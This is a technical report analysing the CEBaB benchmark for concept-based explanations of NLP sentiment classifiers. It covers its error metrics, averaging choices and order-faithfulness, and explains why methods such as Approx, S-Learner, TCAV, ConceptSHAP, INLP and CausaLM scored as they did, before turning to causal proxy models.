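The norm difference gives a perfect score to the exact opposite, an explanation in which inedible food raises the rating. It ranks half the effect second, and the zeros and twice the effect tie for last. L2 ranks half the effect first, the zeros next and the opposite last. The cosine distance gives half the effect and twice the effect the same perfect score. It is undefined for the zeros because it would require dividing by zero, so whoever writes the scoring program has to pick a value. The natural choice is 1, the distance at a right angle, which puts the zeros between the correct direction and the opposite one.

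The three distances are not independent. For any single pair,

$$\text{L2}^2=\text{ND}^2+2\,\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert\,\text{Cos}$$

The squared L2 error is the error in size plus the error in direction multiplied by the norms of both vectors. A wrong direction therefore adds little to the error if the estimate has a small norm.

All three distances also ignore the order of the star ratings, because they treat the five ratings as unrelated categories. Suppose the model is certain of four stars for the original and certain of two stars for the edited text. One method estimates that the rating falls to one star, which is nearly right, and another estimates that it rises to five. Both estimates get an L2 distance of 1.41, a cosine distance of 0.5 and a norm difference of 0.

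### Estimates close to zero

If most edits barely change the model's output, a method that always estimates almost no effect will usually be almost right. Its L2 error and norm difference will both be close to the average norm of the reference effects, which is small.

Something like this happened in CEBaB's two-class task, where BERT classifies reviews as good or bad. TCAV, the sensitivity method that was wrong about the coloured bars in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, had an L2 error of 0.31, a norm difference of 0.30 and a cosine distance of 1.00. By the identity above, the L2 error and norm difference can be nearly equal at a cosine distance of 1 only if the estimates are tiny, so the average reference effect must have had a norm of about 0.3. A confident switch from one class to the other has a norm of 1.41, so the average would be about 0.3 if about a fifth of the edits flipped the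 prediction and the rest had no effect.

TCAV's near-zero estimates tied with S-Learner, a method that predicts the model's output from the concept labels, on L2 and norm difference. The two methods differed only on cosine distance, where TCAV scored 1.00 and S-Learner 0.66. With two classes, every effect has the form (d, −d), so the cosine distance for a pair is either 0 or 2. An average of 1.00 means TCAV got the direction right about half the time, as random guessing would.

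But the cosine distance has the opposite weakness, because it gives a change of 0.001 in a probability as much weight as a change of 0.9. Approx, the matching baseline, had by far the lowest L2 error in this task (0.19), but its cosine distance of 0.75 was worse than S-Learner's. This is probably because many pairs have reference effects close to zero, whose direction is mostly noise.

Abraham and colleagues included a random explainer as a control. Its estimate is the difference between two random probability vectors, so it uses no information about the model, the text or the concept. Swapping the two vectors reverses the estimate, so its cosine distance averages 1 whatever the reference effects are. This makes it a good control for direction, but it is a weaker control for L2 because its estimates are substantial in size. In the two-class task it scored 0.60, about twice the error of always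 estimating zero effect. A method could easily beat it on L2 just by making smaller estimates.

The comparison doesn't include an explainer that always estimates zero effect, which would have been a stricter control. TCAV's scores suggest how it would have done. When BERT had to predict the exact number of stars, TCAV had an L2 error of 0.82 and a norm difference of 0.78, so estimating zero every time would have scored about 0.8. The best L2 error of any method in that setting was 0.74, so judged by L2 alone, the methods of 2022 had hardly improved on estimating no effect. The norm difference penalizes tiny estimates more when the true effects are this large, and on that measure the random explainer (0.67) did better than TCAV.

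Errors are also hard to compare between explained models when the effects differ in size. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues explained two models that judge whether a tweet supports or opposes something. The writer's age, gender and job had weaker effects on one model than on the other. When ChatGPT wrote the counterfactual tweets, the L2 error was 0.22 for the model with weaker effects and 0.36 for the other, but the cosine distance was 0.74 for the first and 0.65 for the second. The first model's explanations have a lower L2 error mainly because the effects being estimated were smaller.

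### What the average covers

CEBaB has far more pairs for some changes than for others, so the final score depends on how researchers average. Suppose a method has an error of 1.0 whenever a concept switches between negative and positive, and 0.4 whenever one of the two values is "unknown". With the pair counts of the full dataset, its score would be:

- 0.64 as a plain average over all pairs
- 0.66 if each of the four concepts counts equally
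- 0.60 if each of the 24 directed changes counts equally

The second figure is the highest because 71% of the noise pairs switch between negative and positive, compared with 26% of the food pairs. Differences of this size matter when methods have similar scores, as they did on L2 in 2022.

Abraham and colleagues averaged per concept in their main comparison, while Gat and colleagues averaged over the 24 changes. The choice seems to have made little difference where their results overlap. For Approx with BERT, Abraham and colleagues report an L2 error of 0.81, a cosine distance of 0.61 and a norm difference of 0.44, and Gat and colleagues report 0.81, 0.58 and 0.45. With RoBERTa, Abraham and colleagues report 0.83, 0.60 and 0.45, and Gat and colleagues report 0.79, 0.60 and 0.44. The results are this close even though the two groups trained the models on somewhat different reviews.

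It matters more whether researchers average before or after measuring the distance. Suppose worse food lowers the probability of five stars by 0.6 in one review and has no effect in another. A method that estimates a drop of 0.3 for both is wrong by 0.3 each time, but its average estimate is exactly right. The ICaCE-Error counts both mistakes. Abraham and colleagues also define a CaCE-Error, which compares the average estimate with the average effect and would be zero here. They didn't use it to score methods because they think the most practical question is why a model produced its output for an actual input. Someone who wants to know whether a model treats men and women differently overall might reasonably prefer the CaCE-Error.

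### Order-faithfulness

Many explanation methods produce importance scores with no fixed scale. A score of 3 for food and 1 for service may be informative, but subtracting either from a difference in probabilities makes no sense. Gat and colleagues therefore proposed a requirement that concerns only the ranking. An explanation method $S$ is order-faithful if, for any two concept changes $C_1$ and $C_2$,

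$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)]>\mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \text{CaCE}(C_1)>\text{CaCE}(C_2)$$

In words, the method gives the first change a higher score on average exactly when its true average effect is larger. They regard this as necessary for a faithful explanation and prove a theorem about which kinds of methods satisfy it. Their example is a hiring model, where a user needs to know whether gender counts for more than experience.

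Under this definition, a method either has the property or lacks it. The definition also treats each effect as a single number, although an effect has one entry per class. *LIBERTy* turned the property into a graded score in 2026. For two concept changes to the same text, the score subtracts one reference effect from the other, does the same with the two estimates, and counts the share of entries in which the two differences have the same sign. It then averages these shares over texts and over pairs of changes, so a perfect score is 1.

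For the risotto review, one change could make the food negative and another could make the service positive:

| | Food negative | Service positive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effect | (0.25, 0.25, 0, −0.30, −0.20) | (−0.04, −0.06, −0.10, −0.05, 0.25) | (0.29, 0.31, 0.10, −0.25, −0.45) |
| Estimate | (3, 2, −1, −1, −3) | (−1, 0, 1, −2, 2) | (4, 2, −2, 1, −5) |

The signs agree for one, two and five stars and disagree for three and four, so the order-faithfulness is 3/5, or 0.6. Multiplying all the estimates by 100 would not change this score. The L2 error for the food change, however, is already over 4, which reflects only that the estimates are on a different scale.

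The scale still has to be the same for every concept. A method that inflates its scores for food but not for service will get comparisons wrong. Adding the same vector to every estimate doesn't change the score, because the vector cancels in the subtraction. A method could therefore rank every effect correctly and still attribute a large effect to a concept that has none. The size of the difference between two effects doesn't matter either, so misordering effects of 0.300 and 0.301 lowers the score as much as misordering effects of 0.3 and 0.

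#### Ties

*LIBERTy*'s definition counts the entries that agree in sign and has no separate rule for zeros. Read literally, it means that a zero agrees only with another zero. A method that estimates no effect for any change would then miss every comparison in which the true effects differ, so estimating effects near zero brings no advantage, whereas it does with L2.

Ties could be common when the explained model is a prompted language model. *LIBERTy* instructs GPT-4o to return a single character, 0, 1 or 2, as its prediction. If researchers record only that label, every edit that leaves it unchanged has an effect of exactly zero.

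Ties appear to lower at least one of the published scores. When Llama-3.1 predicted diseases from patients' descriptions, explanations based on counterfactuals written by a language model had an order-faithfulness of 0.10. Random guessing without ties would average about 0.5, so it seems more likely that many differences were exactly zero and counted as misses than that the method got nearly every comparison backwards. If so, a low score can result from outputs that often stayed the same as well as from poor ranking.

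#### Ranking whole concepts

*LIBERTy* has a second version of the score for explanations that rank concepts across a whole dataset. It calculates a concept's true importance by adding up the absolute values of the entries in each average effect, then averaging these sums over the concept's possible changes. The score is the share of concept pairs that the explanation puts in the right order. A dataset with seven concepts has 21 pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowers the score by about 0.05. Because it uses absolute values, this version ranks concepts by how much they matter and ignores whether they raise or lower a prediction.

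### One number from three distances

Later studies often average the three distances into a single score. *LIBERTy* reports this mean as its error distance, and Gat and colleagues give an average over the three distances and five explained models. In the example above, an estimate of half the effect would score 0.17, twice the effect 0.34, all zeros 0.67 (with a cosine distance of 1) and the exact opposite 1.00. This ranking is sensible, and better than the one from the norm difference alone.

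The three distances have different ranges. The cosine distance can reach 2. For differences between probability vectors, the norm difference can't exceed 1.41. L2 can reach 2.83 in principle, but only 1.41 for methods that supply their own counterfactual text, because the original's output then cancels and L2 is the distance between the model's outputs on the two counterfactual texts. For methods without a fixed scale, L2 and the norm difference have no upper limit. A plain mean therefore weights the distances differently in different situations. For the tweet model with weak effects, where direction is hardest to measure, the cosine distance contributes about two thirds of the combined error.

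The mean can also hide large differences between methods. Gat and colleagues tested two ways of picking a stand-in from the reviews that have the wanted concept value. One picked at random. The other picked the review closest to the original according to an encoder (a network that turns texts into vectors) trained to predict star ratings. Both had a combined error of 0.66, but averaging their scores over the five explained models gives quite different profiles:

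| Way of picking the stand-in | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| By the rating encoder | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The rating encoder presumably tends to select reviews with about the same rating as the original. Using one of these as the stand-in makes the estimated effect small, which lowers L2 but leaves little information about direction. Abraham and colleagues write that the best distance depends on whether the user cares more about direction or magnitude. Users need the separate figures to make that choice.

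### The best attainable score

A method gets an error of 0 only if it predicts the model's output on the exact words that one crowdworker happened to write. Even the model's output on a second person's equally good edit would not score 0. For example, the bland edit of the risotto review from the beginning of this report has the output (0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05). Scored against the harsher edit used here, that output has an L2 error of 0.14, a cosine distance of 0.04 and a norm difference of 0.03.

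The best possible method could have a somewhat lower error than a second editor. Suppose the model's outputs on different people's edits vary independently around an average, with a mean squared distance of σ² from it. A method that predicted this average perfectly would have a mean squared L2 error of σ², while a second edit would have 2σ² because it also varies around the average. The theoretical definition of the individual effect uses such an average, so even a method that estimated that effect exactly would have an error above zero on CEBaB.

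Researchers could estimate this floor from the 176 doubly edited pairs in CEBaB by running an explained model on both edits and scoring one against the other. Abraham and colleagues used these pairs to compare readers' star ratings but did not report an ICaCE-Error for them, and nobody else appears to have published one.

The closest published figure is a combined error of 0.09, which Gat and colleagues obtained by adding the human-written counterfactuals to the texts their matching method could choose from. The lowest possible error is 0, which the method reached whenever it picked the right edit, so the 0.09 comes from the cases where it picked another text.

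T5, a language model trained on CEBaB's human edits to write counterfactuals, had a combined error of 0.28 with one generated text and 0.24 with the average of ten. The lowest error a method can reach is therefore at most 0.24, but it might not be much lower. For example, suppose a fully confident model gave the two human edits different star ratings in one pair out of three. Using the second edit to predict the model's output on the first would then give an average L2 error of 0.47, compared with 0.42 for T5 with a single text when explaining BERT. Because the lowest reachable error hasn't been measured, it is hard to know how much of the remaining error comes from the explanation methods and how much from the editors.

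## How six explanation methods and a simple baseline scored in 2022

Abraham and colleagues used CEBaB to score six explanation methods from earlier research, along with the random explainer and a simple baseline they called Approx. Approx replaces the missing counterfactual text with an existing review that has the right concept labels. It matched or beat most of the published methods. How much this result counts against those methods depends on how they work and what information each had.

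### How each method arrives at an estimate

The risotto review praises the food, complains about the service and doesn't mention ambiance or noise. Suppose the goal is to change the sentiment about the food from positive to negative.

#### Comparing the model's outputs

Approx needs a real, unedited review with the labels that the counterfactual would have: negative food, negative service, and nothing about ambiance or noise. "Cold pasta, and the waiter forgot us twice" would do. If several reviews qualify, Approx samples one of them. With $x'$ for this stand-in, the estimate is

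$$\text{Approx}=N(x')-N(x)$$

A separate classifier predicts the concept labels, and its BERT version had a macro-F1 of 0.87 on the test set. If it were right 87% of the time, and its errors on the four concepts were independent, roughly four in ten reviews would have at least one wrong label. The stand-in that Approx picks is about a different restaurant, and because of these errors it often also differs from the wanted counterfactual on a labelled concept.

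CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, is the difference of averages that went wrong in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars. For a change from $c$ to $c'$, the estimate is

$$\text{CONEXP}=\frac{1}{|D_{C=c'}|}\sum_{x\in D_{C=c'}}N(x)-\frac{1}{|D_{C=c}|}\sum_{x\in D_{C=c}}N(x)$$

CONEXP's answer depends only on which concept changes and on its values before and after the change. The benchmark has four concepts with three values each, so CONEXP has only 24 possible answers. It gives the same answer for every review in which food changes from positive to negative.

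S-Learner comes from research on treatment effects. It trains a logistic regression $R$ to predict the explained model's output from the four concept labels. To estimate an effect, it changes one label in the list $\ell$ and subtracts the two predictions:

$$\text{S-Learner}=R(\ell_{C=c'})-R(\ell_{C=c})$$

S-Learner's regression includes all the labels, so it can separate the effect of food from that of service even when good food and good service often occur together. Like Approx, S-Learner uses predicted labels. Two reviews with the same four labels always get the same estimate, but with 81 possible combinations of labels, S-Learner can adapt its estimates to a review more than CONEXP can.

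#### Measuring sensitivity inside the network

The other four methods use the network's internal activations. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations for text $x$, and let $h$ be the last part of the network, which turns those activations into class probabilities, so that $N(x)=h(\phi(x))$.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find out whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, they collect images with stripes and random other images, and train a linear classifier to tell the image model's activations for the two sets apart. The vector $v_C$, at right angles to the linear classifier's boundary, is the direction in which activations become more "striped". They then calculate how fast the zebra score rises when a zebra image's activations are moved slightly in that direction. The original TCAV score is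 the share of zebra images for which the zebra score rises at all.

A share of images isn't an estimate for a single text, so Abraham and colleagues used the rate of change itself. They calculated it for each class $k$ and squeezed it into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function:

$$\text{TCAV}_k=\tanh\big(\nabla h_k(\phi(x))\cdot v_C\big)$$

For CEBaB, the linear classifier learned to distinguish reviews that mention a concept from reviews that don't. Praise and complaints about the food both counted as mentions. The food direction therefore points towards reviews that mention the food, and a mention could raise or lower the rating.

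ConceptSHAP divides credit among a set of concepts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, start by asking whether the set is complete, meaning that the concepts alone are enough to reproduce the model's accuracy. The completeness score is the accuracy above chance that remains when the model has only the concepts to work with, divided by the model's normal accuracy above chance. Each concept then gets its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. One adds the concepts in every possible order, notes how much the score rises when concept $C$ joins, and averages. With $m$ concepts in a set $M$, this is

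$$\text{ConceptSHAP}(C)=\sum_{S\subseteq M\setminus\{C\}}\frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\big[\eta(S\cup\{C\})-\eta(S)\big]$$

In the original method, $\eta$ is the completeness score. Abraham and colleagues replaced it with the class probabilities for one text, so that each concept gets a vector of contributions to that text's prediction. They used the same concept directions as for TCAV.

In a made-up example with two concepts, food and service, the probability of five stars for a glowing review is 0.2 with neither concept, 0.5 with food alone, 0.4 with service alone and 0.8 with both. Food adds 0.3 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its contribution is the average, 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.25 for service. The two contributions add up to 0.6, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.8, as Yeh and colleagues require.

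#### Erasing the concept

INLP (iterative nullspace projection) is the removal technique behind amnesic probing. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it so that a classifier, for hiring decisions for example, could work without information about a protected attribute such as gender. They train a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the attribute from the activations $a$, and then remove the part of the activations that it used:

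$$a\;\rightarrow\;a-\frac{w\cdot a}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

For example, if $a=(3,4)$ and the classifier looks only at the first coordinate, removing its direction leaves $(0,4)$. Other directions may still carry some of the information, so the method trains a new classifier on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier can do better than guessing the most common answer. Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds for each concept.

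CausaLM, which Feder and colleagues had tested on template sentences, retrains a copy of the language model instead of editing the model's activations. The copy learns to produce activations from which a classifier cannot recover the concept, while preserving a control concept. Abraham and colleagues chose the potential confounder most correlated with the concept under study as the control.

Both methods produce activations $\phi_{-C}(x)$ from which the concept should be missing. A new final classifier $h'$, trained on such activations, makes a prediction, and the estimate is the difference from the original prediction:

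$$h'(\phi_{-C}(x))-h(\phi(x))$$

INLP and CausaLM can only represent a change to "unknown". Even if the change being tested is from good food to bad food, they estimate what would happen if the review didn't mention the food.

#### What each method had to go on

| Method | Sees the wanted new value | Concept labels used for the text being explained | Needs from the explained model |
|---|---|---|---|
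| Approx | Yes | All four, predicted | Outputs |
| CONEXP | Yes | Only the concept that changes | Outputs |
| S-Learner | Yes | All four, predicted | Outputs |
| TCAV | No | None | Weights |
| ConceptSHAP | No | None | Weights |
| INLP | No, always removes | None | Weights |
| CausaLM | No, always removes | None | Training procedure |

Abraham and colleagues credit only S-Learner and CausaLM with controlling for confounders. That seems too strict, because Approx also holds the other three concepts fixed when it uses a stand-in that matches on all four labels, at least when the predicted labels are right.

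### The experiment

The explained models were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 (a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019) and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Abraham and colleagues trained each model on the two-class and five-class tasks, and on a three-class task that labels reviews as bad, neutral (three stars) or good. This gave twelve settings, each with five training runs from different random seeds.

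They didn't tune the models for accuracy, since the aim was to compare explanations. In the five-class task, RoBERTa matched BERT's macro-F1 of 0.70, while GPT-2 scored 0.65 and the LSTM 0.60. None of the explanation methods used the edited reviews in the training set. These are the errors for BERT with five classes:

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
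| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Approx is clearly best at estimating the size of effects. S-Learner has the lowest L2 error. INLP has the lowest cosine distance, but its lead over Approx is 0.02 and its standard deviation across the five runs is 0.03, so the two are effectively tied. TCAV is no better than random at estimating the direction of effects, and ConceptSHAP is worse.

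Abraham and colleagues conclude that Approx is the best method for both direction and magnitude. This is right for magnitude, but for direction it is more accurate to say that Approx is as good as any other method. They are also right that most methods cannot beat a simple baseline, although S-Learner beats the baseline on L2 by much more than the variation between runs. The public leaderboard they maintain lists only Approx, S-Learner and INLP.

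#### Other models and tasks

The winner depends on the distance, the number of classes and sometimes the model. This table gives the method with the lowest average error in each of the twelve settings, including ties:

| Distance | Two classes | Three classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Approx on all four models | Approx (BERT); TCAV and INLP (RoBERTa); S-Learner and TCAV (GPT-2); CausaLM (LSTM) | S-Learner on all four models |
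| Cosine | CONEXP on all four models | S-Learner on all four models, tied with Approx on RoBERTa | INLP (BERT, RoBERTa); Approx and S-Learner (GPT-2, LSTM) |
| Norm difference | Approx on all four models | Approx on all four models, tied with S-Learner on GPT-2 | Approx (BERT, RoBERTa, LSTM); S-Learner (GPT-2) |

The most consistent result of the experiment is that Approx has the lowest norm difference, alone or tied, in eleven of the twelve settings. In the twelfth, its norm difference is 0.01 higher than S-Learner's. Approx also has by far the lowest L2 scores in the two-class task, at 0.18 to 0.20 depending on the model, compared with 0.31 or 0.32 for S-Learner.

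INLP is one of the best methods for direction on BERT and RoBERTa, but not on GPT-2. Its cosine distance there is 1.00 in all three tasks, the same as guessing, and hardly varies between runs. CausaLM has the same problem on the LSTM.

With three classes, TCAV ties for the lowest L2 error on two models, and CausaLM has the lowest on the LSTM. These results are odd because the methods' cosine distances there are 0.99 or 1.00, which means they get the direction right no more often than chance.

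### Why the methods failed or succeeded

#### TCAV's estimates were probably close to zero

As the previous section explained, TCAV's nearly equal L2 errors and norm differences for BERT suggest estimates close to zero. The three-class scores, 0.56 and 0.55, fit the same pattern. For a single pair with the five-class scores, the reference effect would have a norm of about 0.82 and TCAV's estimate a norm of about 0.04. Abraham and colleagues don't report the size of the estimates, and averages over many pairs need not behave like a single pair, so this is an inference. But it also accounts for something they found puzzling, which is that TCAV does well on the norm difference with two classes and badly with more. The true effects get larger as the number of classes grows, so an estimate of nearly zero is further off. (They write that TCAV is worse than random with both three and five classes.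 Their scores show this only for five. With three classes it is slightly better than random on all four models.)

The formula naturally produces small estimates. The derivative is a rate of change per unit of distance, and TCAV doesn't measure how far the activations move when someone rewrites a review. If the rewrite moves them by twenty units, the derivative could understate the effect by a factor of about twenty. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by counting only the signs of the derivatives.

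The poor direction scores have a separate cause. TCAV gives one estimate per text and concept, regardless of the change being explained. If the benchmark scores every pair in both orders, from good food to bad and from bad food to good, the two reference effects are exact opposites. If TCAV then returns about the same vector for both texts, any closeness to one effect is offset by distance from the other, and the cosine distances average about 1. A concept direction that mixes praise with complaints makes this outcome more likely.

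Kim and colleagues had described a variant, the relative concept vector, that might have done better. It comes from a classifier that separates two concepts, such as brown hair and black hair. For restaurant reviews, the concepts could be good food and bad food. The user would still have to reverse the vector's sign when the desired change is from good to bad, which means specifying that change as an input to the method.

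#### ConceptSHAP may have had the sign backwards

In the two-class task, ConceptSHAP had a cosine distance of 1.20 for BERT, with a standard deviation of 0.02. It got the direction wrong more often than random guessing would, and too consistently for chance to explain.

The likely explanation is that ConceptSHAP measures a different quantity from CEBaB. In the made-up example above, good food contributed +0.35 to the probability of five stars, but CEBaB measures how much that probability falls when the food stops being good. For every text that expresses an opinion on the concept, the opinion's contribution should have the opposite sign from the effect of removing or reversing it.

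Reversing the sign of all the estimates would turn a cosine distance of 1.20 into 0.80, matching CausaLM's score in that task and close to INLP's 0.79. For three classes, 1.21 would become 0.79. Reversing the sign wouldn't help on GPT-2 or the LSTM, where ConceptSHAP's cosine distance is about 1 in every task. Abraham and colleagues write that understanding the failures of TCAV and ConceptSHAP requires further analysis, but they don't discuss the sign.

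The four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) had a completeness score above 0.9 for every explained model, so their directions held nearly all the information the models needed for their predictions. But the estimated effects were still among the worst in the comparison. A set of concepts can be enough to reproduce a model's predictions without showing how those predictions would change if a concept changed.

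#### INLP got the direction right and the size wrong

INLP's norm difference of 0.73 for BERT is worse than random. The same rough calculation as for TCAV suggests that INLP's estimates had a norm of about 0.11, compared with roughly 0.8 for the true effects. The estimates mostly had the right direction for the change in rating but greatly understated its size.

One reason could be that INLP had not fully removed the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP by removing gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network could still recover gender 85.0% of the time. They expected this, because INLP is designed only to block linear classifiers. The models in the CEBaB experiment, however, had nonlinear final classifiers, which could have kept using any information about the food that the projection left behind.

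The new final classifier is another likely cause. Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer after the projection to restore accuracy on the main task. This suits a hiring model that should stay accurate without using gender, but it is a drawback for an explanation. Once information about the food is removed, the retrained classifier can learn to rely more on the service or the diner's general tone. The prediction then changes less than it would if the opinion about the food disappeared and the classifier stayed the same.

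A third possible reason for the small estimates, described in *Shielded Representations* (2023), is that every projection shortens the activation vector, as in the step from (3,4) to (0,4). Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds on CEBaB, even though linear classifiers were already at chance after four or five. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that for gender in word vectors, a single well-chosen projection blocks linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the remaining information less. The extra rounds on CEBaB were therefore probably unnecessary. But ten directions out of 768 is not many, and the retrained classifier can adjust to shorter vectors, so this reason seems less likely than the other two.

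None of this explains the result for GPT-2, where the cosine distance was exactly 1.00 in every task. That looks more like a breakdown of the procedure than imprecise estimates. It would happen, for instance, if the projection shifted the model's output identically for every text.

#### CausaLM compares two different models

CausaLM did worse than INLP on L2 and cosine for BERT. Abraham and colleagues suggest that methods may succeed on CEBaB because they stay closely connected to the original model. INLP edits the original model's activations and Approx runs the original model, while CausaLM trains a new one. Two separately trained networks will give somewhat different predictions for the same review even if neither has forgotten anything, and CausaLM's estimate includes that difference.

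The suggestion doesn't fit the other results as a general rule. TCAV works directly on the original model's weights and fails. S-Learner, which replaces the model with a simple regression on four labels, has the best L2 error in the five-class task.

For the LSTM, CausaLM's L2 error and norm difference are both 0.76 with five classes and both 0.28 with two, and its cosine distance is 1.00. This most likely means that its estimates were zero or nearly zero, which would also explain why it ranked first on L2 error with three classes.

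#### Why Approx and S-Learner are good at different things

Reviews with the same four labels can get different ratings. For example, two diners may both dislike the food and the service, but one gives one star and the other gives two. Approx picks one such review and uses the model's output for it, while S-Learner in effect averages over all of them. Averaging lowers the L2 error by avoiding large misses, but it also spreads the probability over several ratings, which makes the estimated effects too small. Approx's estimates are realistic in size even when the rating is wrong, because they come from the model's output on a real text.

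Most of this variation disappears with only two classes, since one star and two stars are both "bad". Approx's L2 error of 0.19 for BERT is about what we would expect if the stand-in and the human-written counterfactual fell into different classes in 13% of cases.

The two-class task also shows why CONEXP can have the best cosine distance (0.64 for BERT) but a poor L2 error (0.51). If about a fifth of the edits flip the prediction and the rest do nothing, a method that always gave the correct average effect would be too high for most texts and far too low for the others. Its L2 error would be about 0.47, compared with 0.30 for always estimating zero. Most of CONEXP's error in this task could therefore come from giving every text the same estimate, with little of it due to confounding between the concepts.

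### Whether the comparison was fair

#### Unequal information

Three of the methods see the new value the concept is meant to take, which gives them an advantage over the four that don't. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and use it to explain the ranking. Approx and S-Learner have the most information and do best, CONEXP has less, and TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM have the least. They see CEBaB as a way to compare methods with different assumptions and requirements. They also note that INLP does well on direction without the extra information, and suggest that a version with it might clearly beat Approx.

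If the benchmark scores each pair in both orders, the pair counts for the full dataset imply that about 30% of the changes start from a text that doesn't mention the concept. A method that can't tell whether praise or a complaint will be added can only guess the direction of the rating change. In the other 70%, the starting text shows the direction, because removing praise and turning it into a complaint both lower the rating. In the two-class task, a method that did as well as CONEXP on the 70% and guessed on the rest would have a cosine distance of about 0.75 for BERT.

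INLP (0.79) and CausaLM (0.80) are close to that, so missing information could explain most of their error in direction. It can't explain TCAV's 1.00 or ConceptSHAP's 1.20, because those two methods were given the same texts.

Another reply to the objection is practical. Someone who asks what the model would have predicted if the food had been bad knows which change they mean, so a method that can't use that information is less useful for answering the question, however sound it is otherwise. Approx also has a disadvantage, because it never uses the explained model's internals. The results support using Approx over these versions of TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM when concept labels are available, but they don't show that a model's activations are a worse source of explanations than its outputs.

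#### Changes that erasure methods cannot express

INLP and CausaLM can estimate only removals, and removals make up about 30% of the changes if each pair counts in both orders. Another 30% add an opinion where there was none, so an erasure method has nothing to erase and should estimate zero effect. In the remaining 40%, praise turns into a complaint or the reverse, and even a perfect removal covers only part of the effect. For example, when a complaint about the food becomes praise, removing the complaint accounts for only about half of the average rise in BERT's rating.

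Abraham and colleagues call this an inherent drawback of CausaLM and say INLP has the same limit, but they scored both methods on all the changes and did not report separate results for removals. Reporting those results would have been the simplest way to answer the objection.

The published averages allow an estimate of how much the limit matters. A perfect eraser would get every removal right but give the same answer when the wanted change is a reversal. Based on the pair counts and BERT's average shifts in stars, its total error would be about half that of a method that always estimates zero. Always estimating zero would have given an L2 error of about 0.82, compared with 0.80 for INLP and 0.86 for CausaLM. This comparison is rough because it mixes errors in stars with errors in probability vectors, but the gap is large. The mismatch between erasure and the benchmark's questions explains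 some of the error, but the estimates of size would probably still be poor if the test covered only removals.

#### Global methods applied to single texts

TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM originally described a model's behaviour over a whole class or dataset, so Abraham and colleagues had to change each of them to get an estimate for one review. For TCAV, they cite a remark by Kim and colleagues that one could also use a measure that accounts for the size of the sensitivities. This justifies using the derivative, but Kim and colleagues didn't propose it as a prediction of how far a probability would move. Kim and colleagues also relied on a check with no counterpart in the CEBaB experiment. They trained each concept vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5.

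The researchers changed ConceptSHAP more. The original method measures a concept's share in a model's accuracy, which has no direction, so it could not have made the sign error described above. The researchers changed CausaLM the least of the three, leaving out only the final averaging step.

CEBaB's scores therefore apply to the adapted versions. Goyal and colleagues provide better evidence on TCAV's original use because they applied the class-wide score unchanged. In one test, they pasted an object into 60% of their bathroom photographs and 40% of their shower photographs. The object's true effect on the probability of "bathroom" was 0.13, but TCAV scored it 0.72. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the true effect was 0.69 and the TCAV score was 1.00.

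## Explanation methods that use counterfactual texts, 2022 to 2023

The six methods that Abraham and colleagues compared were designed for settings where no counterfactual texts are available. CEBaB's training set contains thousands of them, and two groups that included creators of the benchmark soon developed explanation methods that use such texts. One group trained a network to predict how the explained model would respond to a counterfactual that nobody has written. The other had a language model write the counterfactual, or searched for the closest existing review. Both groups' errors were roughly 40% to 50% lower than those reported in 2022.

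### Training a copy of the explained model

A Causal Proxy Model is a copy of the explained model with extra training, so that it can also predict the effect of changing a concept. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced it in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. The proxy $P$ starts with the same weights as the explained model $N$. On an ordinary review $x$, it has to keep giving the same output as $N$:

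$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mimic}}=\text{CE}\big(N(x),\,P(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$, which is lowest when the second vector of probabilities equals the first. The other objective needs an edit pair. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the counterfactual text, and let $t$ be an artificial word that stands for the wanted change, such as "food: negative". The researchers append $t$ to the original review and train the proxy to give the output that $N$ gives for the counterfactual text:

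$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IN}}=\text{CE}\big(N(\tilde{x}),\,P(x;t)\big)$$

For the risotto review, the proxy's input is the original text plus the artificial word, and it is trained to match the explained model's output for "The risotto was bland, and we waited an hour for it." CEBaB needs twelve artificial words because it has four concepts with three values each. The counterfactual objective has three times the weight of the first objective. After training, the estimated effect is $P(x;t)-N(x)$, which requires only the original review.

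A second version signals the change inside the network, with the kind of swap that Geiger and colleagues used to test where a network stores a partial sum. In BERT's tenth layer, the researchers reserve 192 of the 768 dimensions of one activation vector for each concept. To ask about bad food, they run the proxy on any review $s$ that complains about the food, copy the food slice $H_s$, and paste it in while the proxy processes the risotto review:

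$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HI}}=\text{CE}\big(N(\tilde{x}),\,P_{H\leftarrow H_s}(x)\big)$$

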